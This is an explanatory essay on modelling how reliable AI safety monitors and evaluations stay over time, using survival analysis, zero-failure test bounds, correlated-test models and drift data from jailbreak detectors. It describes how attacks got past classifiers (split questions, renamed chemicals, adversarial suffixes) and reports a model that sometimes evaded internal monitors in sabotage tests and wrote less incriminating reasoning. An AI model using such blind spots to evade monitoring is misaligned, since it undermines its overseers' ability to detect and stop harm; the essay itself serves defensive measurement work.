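# Modelling the reliability of deployed AI safety monitors and evaluations over time

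## What it means for a monitor or an evaluation to be reliable over time

Developers of large AI models rely on two kinds of check. A safety monitor is a classifier, probe or reviewing model that runs during deployment and flags dangerous inputs, outputs or actions. An evaluation is a test, run on a stated date, whose result the developer uses to justify a decision about the model, such as releasing it. In both cases, people depend for months on a measurement taken on one day, while users, attackers and often the model itself change. Reliability engineering is the discipline of predicting how long things will keep working. It began with nineteenth-century insurers who needed to price cover for ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The chapter compares quality to a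 snapshot at the start of a product's life, and reliability to a motion picture of the days that follow.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (users, inputs, tools, likely attacks) and evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. A figure such as "98% detection" doesn't, on its own, specify what counts as an attack, what traffic the testers used, or how long ago they used it.

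### Monitors and evaluations

Text classifiers score what the user writes or what the model writes back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one classifier for inputs and one for outputs on Anthropic's Claude models. Together they raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past such a pair. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful question over several functions in a piece of code and told the model to reassemble it. In another, the model replaced the names of chemicals with innocuous words, and the output classifier scored only the answer, without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores each stretch of the answer together with the question.

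A probe is much smaller, often a logistic regression. Its input is the monitored model's activations, the numbers that the model already computes as it processes text, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe converts the activations into a score between 0 and 1, and the system intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ flags fewer harmless requests but lets more attacks through, so an error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system runs a probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and text classifier. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

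A reviewing model reads the whole record of a session, including the AI agent's actions. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's reviewer of its internal coding agents checked sessions within 30 minutes of their ending and had covered tens of millions of them in five months. A flag raised half an hour after a session ends may help an investigation, but it can't stop the action, so the definition of failure has to include a time limit. By September 2026 OpenAI had all three kinds of monitor around a single model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists system-level classifiers, classifiers on activations, and classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt activity that looks unauthorised.

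*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a monitor which is itself an AI agent inherits the reliability limits of the agents it supervises, and describes building monitors that fail independently of those agents as an open problem. When several monitors fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a member of the team wrote that several different monitors, some of them older models, check every session. The extra monitors add less if they share many causes of failure.

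A monitor keeps handling new cases and can get each one right or wrong, whereas an evaluation ends when the testers record the result. From then on, the developer has a dated claim. OpenAI at first judged that Astra might reach the level of cybersecurity capability that its safety rules label Critical. On 1 September 2026, after more tests, it announced that Astra did reach that level. Nothing had broken in the meantime, but the first judgement had gone out of date, and anyone still relying on it in September would have been misled.

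### Three ways of failing

A demand is a case that the monitor should flag. The miss rate is the probability that the monitor fails to flag a demand. Machine-learning researchers call it the false negative rate, and reliability engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, and some safety researchers call it the monitor's coverage. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.

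*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) includes a small driving case that shows how to calculate a monitor's miss rate. In 100 difficult scenarios, a neural network for detecting pedestrians fell short of its safety requirement 31 times and gave no internal sign of trouble. Each of these failures was a demand on a separate monitor, which caught 29 of them, for a detection rate of 93.5% and a miss rate of 6.5%. The other 69 runs are relevant only to false alarms. Dividing the two misses by all 100 runs would give a miss rate of 2%, less than a third of the correct figure.

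A monitor that is working properly still misses some attacks. If its normal miss rate is 2%, about one attack in fifty gets through.

Monitors can also lose accuracy gradually. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, so a product change that led users to paste in whole documents could worsen a probe's error rates even if the probe stayed the same. A monitor is stale if its developer has left it unchanged and it has lost accuracy because the model it reads has changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives reason to worry about staleness. Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during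 certain sabotage tasks. Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, but a monitor that depends on written reasoning has less evidence to use after such a change.

Finally, a monitor can stop working altogether without any visible sign. For example, an engineer might open a new route for traffic and forget to connect the classifier to it, or a change of data format might mean that the classifier receives empty text, while the product runs as before. This is a hidden failure, which stays hidden until a test or a missed demand reveals it, and a missed demand reveals it only if somebody traces the harm back to the monitor. The usual remedy is a scheduled test (process engineers say "proof test") meant to reveal hidden failures, for example by sending the monitor attacks that it should flag. Test coverage is the share of possible hidden failures that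 such a test would reveal. Unavailability is the average fraction of time that the monitor spends in a hidden failed state, which depends on how often the tests take place. A renewal is a repair that returns the monitor to the condition of a new one.

It is useful to distinguish a monitor's miss rate on one date, a gradual rise in that rate, and a sudden stop, because they call for different measurements. Testing the monitor on a labelled set of attacks gives the miss rate on that date, and repeating the test shows any gradual rise. A sudden stop needs a model of how long the monitor works before it stops.

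### Survival and hazard

Let T be the time from launch until the monitor stops working. The survival function R(t) is the probability that T exceeds t, meaning the monitor still works at age t. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at age t among monitors that have survived to that age. If f(t) is the probability density of T, then h(t) = f(t)/R(t). For example, if 1,000 devices enter service, 500 are still working after a year, and 20 of those fail in the thirteenth month, the hazard in that month is about 20 in 500, or 4% per month. Dividing by the original 1,000 would give 2% per month, which approximates f(t) rather than h(t).

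Each function determines the other. Write H(t) for the cumulative hazard, the area under h from 0 to t, and then R(t) = exp(−H(t)).

For many mechanical and electronic products, a plot of the hazard against age looks like the side view of a bathtub. It starts high and falls over the first weeks or months, as units with manufacturing defects drop out. A long flat stretch follows, and then the hazard climbs again as materials wear out. The exponential model describes the flat stretch. If the hazard is a constant λ, then H(t) = λt, so

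R(t) = exp(−λt),

and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential* points out that no other lifetime distribution has a constant failure rate.

Suppose a monitor has a constant rate of total failure, λ = 1/24 per month, so that it fails once per 24 months on average. A new monitor has a 1 − exp(−1/24) = 4.1% chance of failing in its first month. Its chance of surviving 12 months is R(12) = 60.7%, and its chance of surviving 13 months is R(13) = 58.2%. A monitor that has already run for a year therefore has a 58.2/60.7 = 95.9% chance of lasting one more month, and again a 4.1% chance of failing. The model is called memoryless because the time a monitor has already survived doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. People who take the 24-month average for a lifespan will overestimate how long most monitors last, since half fail within 16.6 months and only 37% reach month 24.

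All of this assumes that λ is known. If the developer is unsure of λ, a year without failures is some evidence that it is low, so the forecast for next month should improve a little. The forecast improves because the developer has learned more about the monitor, even though the monitor itself has not become more reliable with age.

A product that wears out has a rising hazard. In NIST's example, 30% of car fuel pumps fail within five years of typical use. With the same parameters, a new pump has a 3.1% chance of failing in its first year, while a pump that has survived four years has a 9.6% chance of failing in its fifth. An owner therefore has good reason to replace an old pump before it fails. Under the exponential model, by contrast, replacing a working monitor with an identical new one does not reduce the chance of failure.

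Developers repair monitors, which complicates applying a hazard rate to them. NIST reserves that term for the first failure of units that nobody repairs. For repaired systems, it counts failures over time and uses a rate of occurrence of failures, because a repair can leave a system as good as new, better or worse. The hazard rate still applies if every repair is a renewal, meaning that it leaves the monitor as good as new and time is counted again from zero. A patch that fixes one fault but leaves a neighbouring one in place doesn't meet that condition.

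### Why the constant rate suits hardware better

Engineers had decent reasons for adopting the constant failure rate. Most hardware spends most of its life on the flat part of the bathtub curve. Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* gives the example of transistors, resistors and similar components, which usually don't wear out within the lifetime of the product they are in. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* adds that the model fits complex systems whose components have mixed lifetimes. The intuition is that when many parts of different ages fail for different reasons, their failures don't cluster at any one time.

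People also adopted the model because it has only one parameter, which is about as many as anyone can estimate from the few failures that good hardware produces. Convention then reinforced its use. Fries notes in *Hardware Data Analysis* that the standards and handbooks that list failure rates also assume the flat period. HBK's *Limitations of the exponential distribution for reliability analysis*, a page from a vendor that sells its own methods, calls the general use of the model an unsupported assumption kept for simplicity. That criticism seems fair for parts that wear, but weaker for the electronics just described.

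Software fails when an input triggers a fault in its design, not because parts wear out. In the simplest case, every copy fails on that input every time. A thousand installations of one classifier are therefore closer to one unit than to a thousand, and the classifier's reliability can't be estimated by counting how many installations still work after a given time.

Inputs can still produce a constant failure rate. If the inputs that trigger a fault arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the waiting time until the first failure is exponential, regardless of how the software works internally. NIST mentions cosmic-ray particles as a natural process of this kind. A steady rate is a doubtful assumption for safety monitors, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again and may pass it on. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as normal for adversaries to devise new attacks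 against defences that used to hold. Total stops are also unevenly spaced, since many of them will come from changes that engineers make, and those cluster around releases. A constant rate might therefore be a fair average over two years but a poor estimate for the week of a big migration. Whether it fits a given monitor should be tested against failure records.

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the whole bathtub curve to AI systems: early failures come from flawed design or training data, random failures from unexpected inputs, and wear-out failures from new data that have moved beyond what the system learned. The early and wear-out phases fit only loosely. The post puts early failures in the development phase, whereas NIST's curve begins when a customer first uses the product. The wear-out happens in the world outside the system, so unlike a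 worn bearing, the system regains its old accuracy if the old traffic returns. The post also suggests that an AI system passes through several partly overlapping bathtubs, which fits better because every retraining or change of model can introduce new early failures.

### A running example

The calculations in the following sections use one invented monitor, which guards a chat service. No developer has published these figures.

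| Quantity | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 a day | |
| Demands | 20 a day | 600 in a 30-day month |
| Miss rate at launch | 2% | 12 missed demands a month |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1,000 false flags a day |
| Silent total failure | one per 24 months on average | λ = 1/24, a 4.1% chance each month |

The monitor's false alarm rate lies between the rates for the two Anthropic systems, 0.38% and 0.05%. Those are refusal and flag rates, but the difference is slight because nearly every flag is false when demands are this rare. On a normal day the monitor raises about 1,020 flags, of which fewer than 20 are correct.

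That ratio is why a total failure can stay hidden. Suppose flagged messages are blocked automatically, nobody sorts the true flags from the false, and software resets the threshold every day so that 0.1% of messages get a flag. If a faulty update then corrupts the classifier, it will still flag about a thousand messages a day, but more or less at random, and it will catch almost no demands. The daily total drops by about 20 flags, which is less than it normally varies by chance from one day to the next. Staff who sorted the flags would notice within a day or two that the true ones had gone. Until someone notices, the service misses 600 demands a month instead of 12, so one month of failure lets through as many demands as fifty ordinary months.

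## Measuring the miss rate at launch

The hypothetical monitor starts with a miss rate of 2%. The developer of a real monitor would have to measure that rate with a test. The tester defines a miss, sets the threshold at a stated false alarm rate, collects attacks like those the monitor will face, checks their labels, and uses the results to estimate how high the true miss rate could be. The final calculation takes one line, but a mistake in an earlier step can make the estimate wrong by a factor of five or more.

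### Preparing the test

To define a miss, the tester must decide what counts as one demand on the monitor and how soon a flag must come. Suppose an attacker spreads one request over six messages and the monitor flags only the last. The monitor has missed five demands out of six if each message counts as a demand, but none if the whole attack counts as one and the flag came in time to stop the answer. Either definition can be sensible, but the tester should choose one before seeing any results, because afterwards they will be tempted to settle every doubtful case in the monitor's favour.

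The tester next sets the threshold using ordinary traffic. In the running example, the tester could score 100,000 messages and place the threshold so that 100 of them exceed it, which gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%. About two of the 100,000 would be real demands, too few to change that rate much. A sample of 1,000 messages would be too small, since the threshold would depend on the single highest score. The final test should also exclude any attacks used for tuning, because a threshold chosen to catch a particular set of attacks will perform better on that set than on new ones.

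Finding attacks that resemble the ones the monitor will face is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that tests can predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. They point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

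The measured miss rate depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Suppose 95% of the demands on the chat service are plain requests, of which the monitor misses 1%, and 5% are disguised requests, of which it misses 21%. The overall miss rate is 2%, but a test set of only plain requests would give 1%, and one with equal numbers of each would give 11%. The tester can correct for an unrepresentative mix by measuring the two rates separately and weighting them by the expected shares, but those shares are a forecast of what attackers will do.

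Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured miss rate. If 2% of the cases labelled as attacks are actually harmless, a good monitor will leave nearly all of these unflagged and the tester will count each one as a miss, so a true miss rate of 2% will be measured as about 4%. Collecting the attacks from the monitor's own past flags is more dangerous, because this leaves out every attack the monitor missed. The measured miss rate will then be close to zero however many attacks get through in practice.

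The software that runs the test can be faulty too, for instance if it records a pass whenever the monitor times out. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Once tests are long, they said, confidence in a claim depends more on whether people can trust the test software and its pass-or-fail judgements. One simple check is to run part of the test with the monitor disconnected and confirm that the software records every attack as a miss.

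### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the true miss rate, and assume that the test cases are independent, so that the result on one case doesn't change the probability of a miss on the next. The monitor then passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a monitor with an unacceptable miss rate would rarely manage this. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, then

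(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 2%, the right-hand side is 148.3, so the tester needs 149 passes without a miss. For p = 0.1%, it is 2,994.2, so they need 2,995. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p, which people call the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
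|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% means that a monitor that misses more than 2% of attacks would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this monitor's miss rate is at most 2%. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with Bayes' theorem. If the prior treats all miss rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the monitor catches all 149 attacks, the probability that its miss rate is at most 2% is 95.2%, so the two approaches happen to agree here. Littlewood and Strigini expect them to agree within a factor of ten unless the tester starts with extremely strong beliefs.

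A monitor with a true miss rate of 2%, like the one in the running example, will nearly always fail the 149-case test because it misses about three of the cases on average. Even a monitor with a 1% miss rate has only a 22% chance of missing none. A developer who expects some misses should therefore plan a larger test. If the monitor misses 20 of 1,000 cases, the estimated miss rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. At that upper bound, the chat service would have about 17 missed demands a month instead of 12.

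The tester also has to choose the number of cases in advance. Someone who plans for 149 cases and sees one miss might extend the test to 236, because the table allows one miss at that size. A monitor with a 2% miss rate would then have two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly accepting it would rise from about 5% to 7.5%. Repairing the monitor after a miss is a better response, but the repaired monitor needs a fresh set of cases. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time without a failure from the fix. These sample sizes are for a claim about one date, and detecting a later decline needs a separate calculation.

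### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Each tenfold cut in the target miss rate requires ten times as many clean cases. Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this scaling to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. One copy of the software would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

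Butler and Finelli then checked whether reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, could shorten the wait. They fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failure. Anyone who wants assurance of a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test must, in effect, have believed in the million before the test. If all miss rates are treated as equally likely at the start, then after 149 passes the chat monitor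 has a 50% chance of catching all of the next 149 demands, which the service receives in about a week.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and testers can run much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 16 days for a system with one input a month. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. Safety monitors come closer to qualifying, because a developer can store attacks and run them through a classifier far faster than the 20 a day that arrive in the running example.

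Testing a monitor is usually limited more by the supply of realistic, correctly labelled attacks than by computing time. Suppose the developer wants the monitor to miss fewer than one demand in ten years on average. The chat service will receive 73,000 demands in that time, so the miss rate has to be below 1 in 73,000, and the zero-failure test needs about 219,000 attacks. A language model could write that many, but a large share would probably be variations on a few themes, and the formula applies only to independent cases.

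None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can show. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it, and how much they can spend. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand, although later authors often credited them with one.

### Test cases that resemble one another

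Suppose the 149 attacks are really 15 originals with their paraphrases, in fourteen groups of ten and one of nine. If the monitor catches one member of a group, it will probably catch the others, so the later ones add less information. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

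where m is the size of the groups and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. If ρ is 0, the cases are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, every group gives ten identical results and counts as one case. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the tester divides 149 by 5.5 and gets about 27. The zero-failure bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/27), or about 10.5%. A developer who reported 2% would have understated the bound by a factor of five.

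Adding paraphrases hardly helps. With ρ = 0.5, 15 originals count for at most 15/0.5 = 30 independent cases, however many paraphrases the tester writes, so the bound on the miss rate stays above 9%. To support a bound of 2% with groups of ten, the tester would need 82 originals, or 820 cases in total.

When a test finds no misses, the effective sample size gives only an approximate bound on the miss rate. The formula gives the right variance for an estimated miss rate, but the chance of seeing no misses also depends on how the misses are spread over the groups. If each group's miss rate is drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with the same within-group correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 6.7%. The 10.5% bound is therefore cautious in that case, but even 6.7% is more than three times the 2% that the developer hoped for.

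The tester also needs a value for ρ, but can't estimate it from a run with no misses, because there is no clustering to examine. One option is to raise the threshold until the monitor misses some attacks, then check whether those misses fall in the same groups. The correlation at the real threshold may differ, but this estimate is better than assuming zero.

### The Klotz model

Results can also depend on the order of the cases, for example if the test software breaks halfway through and records only passes from then on. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are the miss rate, x, and the probability that a miss is followed by another miss, λ. The results are independent if λ = x, while misses and passes both come in clusters if λ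 is larger than x.

The model also requires the miss rate to be the same at every position in the sequence. This fixes the probability q that a miss follows a pass. A miss occurs either after another miss, with probability xλ, or after a pass, with probability (1 − x)q, and the two must add up to x. Therefore

q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

The first case is a pass with probability 1 − x, and each later one is a pass with probability 1 − q, given that all the earlier ones were. So

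P(n passes) = (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the results are independent, a poor monitor with x = 5% passes all 149 cases with probability 0.95¹⁴⁹, or 0.05%, so the test will almost certainly expose it. If λ = 0.9, then q is only 0.53% and the probability of passing all 149 cases is about 43%. The misses then come in runs of ten on average, with about 190 passes between runs, so a test of 149 cases can easily fall into a gap. A tester who knew that λ was 0.9 could claim only that the miss rate is below about 16%.

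In the extreme case λ = 1, every result repeats the first, so the poor monitor passes with probability 95% however many cases the test has.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers don't normally know λ, and they may have some doubt even if they think their cases are independent. Salako and Zhao ask the tester for a prior distribution for the miss rate, and for the probabilities that successive results are positively dependent (λ above x) and negatively dependent (λ below x, so that passes and misses tend to alternate). They also require the tester to be fairly confident in the target miss rate before the test, but not so confident that testing would be pointless.

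Many joint distributions of x and λ fit these few beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. Salako and Zhao prove which distribution gives this lowest confidence. It places the probability of positive dependence at λ = 1, on miss rates worse than the target, where a poor system is most likely to produce a long clean run. It places the probability of negative dependence at λ = 0, on miss rates better than the target, where a good system is least likely to produce one.

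Salako and Zhao apply this to the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Three hypothetical assessors start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the target. Each is 90% sure that test results are independent, and gives 5% to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. If the assessors simply assumed independence, their confidence would rise towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulated. The conservative confidence, which allows for dependence, nearly matches this at first, then grows more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that it will eventually fall whenever the probability of positive dependence is above zero. The probability of negative dependence makes no visible difference, because a long run of passes is evidence against alternating results.

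Passing more tests can, surprisingly, make a developer less confident, as a small example for the chat monitor with invented beliefs shows. Before the test, the developer is 75% sure that the miss rate is 0.2% and 25% sure that it is just above the 2% target. In the worst case, 5 of those 25 percentage points go to a bad monitor with λ = 1. The table shows the developer's confidence that the monitor meets the target. Its last column applies the same 5% doubt equally to good and bad monitors.

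| Passes without a miss | Independence assumed | 5% doubt, worst case | 5% doubt, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 149 | 97.8% | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67.4% | 91.6% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 3.6% | 76.2% |

After 3,000 cases, even the good monitor should have missed about six, and its chance of missing none is 0.25%. The bad monitor with perfectly dependent results has a 98% chance of missing none, so the clean run is about 400 times as likely with it as with the good monitor. The developer initially considered the good monitor 15 times as likely as this bad one, but after the clean run the bad one is much more likely.

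### Whether such a pessimistic prior is reasonable

The suspicion behind the worst case is reasonable. Salako and Zhao mention that an unreliable system could keep passing because the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or because failures are mistaken for passes. Both are plausible for AI monitors. If a monitor expected to miss six cases in 3,000 misses none, the developer has good reason to inspect the test.

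The fall to zero, though, comes from putting all the doubt on bad monitors. A harness that records only passes will do so for good and bad monitors alike. If the developer spreads the doubt evenly, confidence peaks at about 97% and then gradually returns to roughly 75% (last column of the table). This is a more sensible forecast, because a broken test gives no information about the monitor and should leave the developer's initial beliefs unchanged. Salako and Zhao would reply that the worst case is consistent with everything the assessor has stated, and that ruling it out takes further evidence. That is a fair defence of the method as a check on how much a claim depends on independence, but it doesn't make 3.6% a good estimate of the chance that the monitor meets its target.

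Developers can collect such further evidence. If they draw the cases at random from a large pool and the monitor keeps no memory between cases, any dependence between results must come from how people built the pool or recorded the results. Developers can check the pool by counting the distinct originals in it, and the recording by running the test with the monitor disconnected. Reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% makes a large difference at moderate sample sizes. In the worst case, it raises confidence after 1,000 passes from 67% to 91%, but confidence after 3,000 passes is still only 16%.

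Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from a long run without failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without a failure. For one set of prior beliefs, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0047% if the tests are assumed to be independent, but 10% if there is a 0.35% probability that they are positively dependent.

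The same paper describes two situations in which confidence doesn't collapse. In one, the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. A faultless system passes every test, so a long run without failures can't count against that possibility, and confidence levels off below certainty. Salako and Zhao consider this assumption realistic for simple nuclear protection software but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. It is unrealistic for a classifier that reads free text for the same reason.

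In the other situation, the system fails a few times during the test. Perfect dependence would make every result the same, so a single miss among many passes rules it out. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more passes, and only if the assessor began with more belief in a very reliable system than in positive dependence. A test with two scattered misses in several thousand cases can therefore be better evidence than one with no misses, at least for a developer who has some doubt about the test itself.

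Salako and Zhao also state several limits of the Klotz model. It treats all failures alike, and each result depends directly only on the one before. The miss rate and the type of dependence stay fixed, so the model can't represent a software update that adds or removes faults, or failures that become more common at certain times. A developer might retrain a monitor every few weeks, and attackers may arrive in waves, so the model suits a launch test better than a year of operation. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point that interests them, which takes even more tests than estimating a constant rate.

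## Estimating the loss from changing inputs and attackers

A launch test measures the monitor's miss rate on the traffic and attacks of one date. Later, different people may use the service, the developer may change the rules on what counts as a violation, and attackers may try new methods. Each of these changes affects the error rates differently, even if the monitor and its threshold stay the same.

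Suppose the chat monitor's scores for harmless messages and for attacks both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. For a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 2%, the threshold must be 3.09 above the average score for harmless messages and 2.05 below the average score for attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
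|---|---|---|
| None (launch) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harmless messages score 0.5 higher | 2% | 0.48% |
| Same, and the developer raises the threshold to compensate | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Attacks score 0.5 lower | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| A new rule adds two demands a day, of which the monitor flags 40% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

### New users, new rules and new attacks

New users with harmless but unusual requests mainly affect the false alarm rate. In the second row, the monitor raises about 4,800 false flags a day instead of 1,000. The developer will probably raise the threshold to remove the extra flags, which triples the miss rate. A monitor can therefore miss a larger share of attacks even if the attacks themselves don't change. New users may also bring more attacks. If demands double to 40 a day, missed demands double to 24 a month, even though the miss rate stays at 2%.

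*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports this trade-off in MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. With its threshold set to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, MTK gave between 11.6% and 27.2% on harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four chat models it was reading. For one of these models, Llama-2, resetting the threshold using real prompts reduced the false alarm rate to 5.4%, but average detection over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The comparison was between two sources of prompts, not two dates, so it doesn't show how quickly traffic changes.

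A rule change alters the correct answers but not the monitor's output. In the last row of the table, the developer bans something that the service used to allow, which adds two demands a day, and 1.2 of them get through. If the developer starts to allow something that was banned, flags that used to be correct become false alarms. The old test set will not reveal either effect until someone relabels it.

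Attackers can raise the miss rate without affecting the false alarm rate, so counting flags on harmless traffic won't reveal the problem. Tehabsim and colleagues gave MTK 850 harmful requests that ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of characters meant to stop the model from refusing. On Llama-3, MTK flagged 0.7% of the requests with the suffix and 96.9% without it.

Fixing such a gap can make a monitor worse at detecting other attacks. Adding examples of suffix attacks to MTK's stored prompts raised its detection of those attacks on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered its average detection of the other eleven kinds from 78.5% to 72.7%.

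### A detector left unchanged for nine months

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a detector's miss rate changed over calendar time. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, all dated between February and December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Nobody had recorded how often people used each one, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, they drew half in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices who choose something well known, and half in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The other 900 jailbreaks came mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers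 checked these by hand.

A small language model was trained on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks and then left unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The dataset averages about 360 jailbreaks per 28 days, so a miss rate of 0.2% is about one miss and 5.5% is about 20. With one miss in 360 cases, the 95% upper bound on the starting miss rate is 1.3%, so the rate might have risen about fourfold rather than 27-fold. The jailbreaks also resemble one another, because the 3,000 from JailbreakChat combine each of only 76 prompts with many harmful questions. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases would carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. A single prompt that became popular could then noticeably change a month's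 miss rate.

A developer applying this result to another monitor has to decide which aspect of it to assume still holds. The running example has the same false alarm rate, 0.1%, but starts with a miss rate of 2%. The three calculations below all reproduce the rise that Piet and colleagues measured.

| Assumption about the nine-month change | Miss rate after nine months | Missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|
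| The miss rate rises by the same 5.3 percentage points | 7.3% | 44 |
| Attack scores fall by the same amount, on the bell-curve model | 22% | 132 |
| The miss rate grows by the same factor of 27.5 | 55% | 330 |

The last estimate is the least trustworthy, because the factor depends almost entirely on a starting rate calculated from about one miss. Choosing between the other two is harder, because lower scores are a plausible mechanism but real scores may not follow a bell curve. Piet and colleagues did find that their detector's confidence in jailbreaks declined gradually. The range is 44 to 132 missed demands, so the published figure gives a developer reason to expect a loss but can't replace measurements on the developer's own monitor.

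### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the previous week's detector labelled them, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. The table gives miss rates at two false alarm rates. On the chat service in the running example, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 10,000 false flags a day, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

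| Detector and test period | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, all nine months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Trained once, last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels, all nine months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, all nine months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

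The researchers estimated from ten runs that the nine-month figures for the detector trained once have a margin of 2 percentage points either way. The margins for the retrained detectors are below 0.1 points.

A detector can stay up to date without new human labels by training on its own labels, if attacks change slowly enough that this week's detector still recognises most of next week's. Its correct labels then train the next version on new variants before they differ too much from the old ones. But if the detector misses a variant, that variant enters the training data as a harmless prompt, and the next version learns to let it through.

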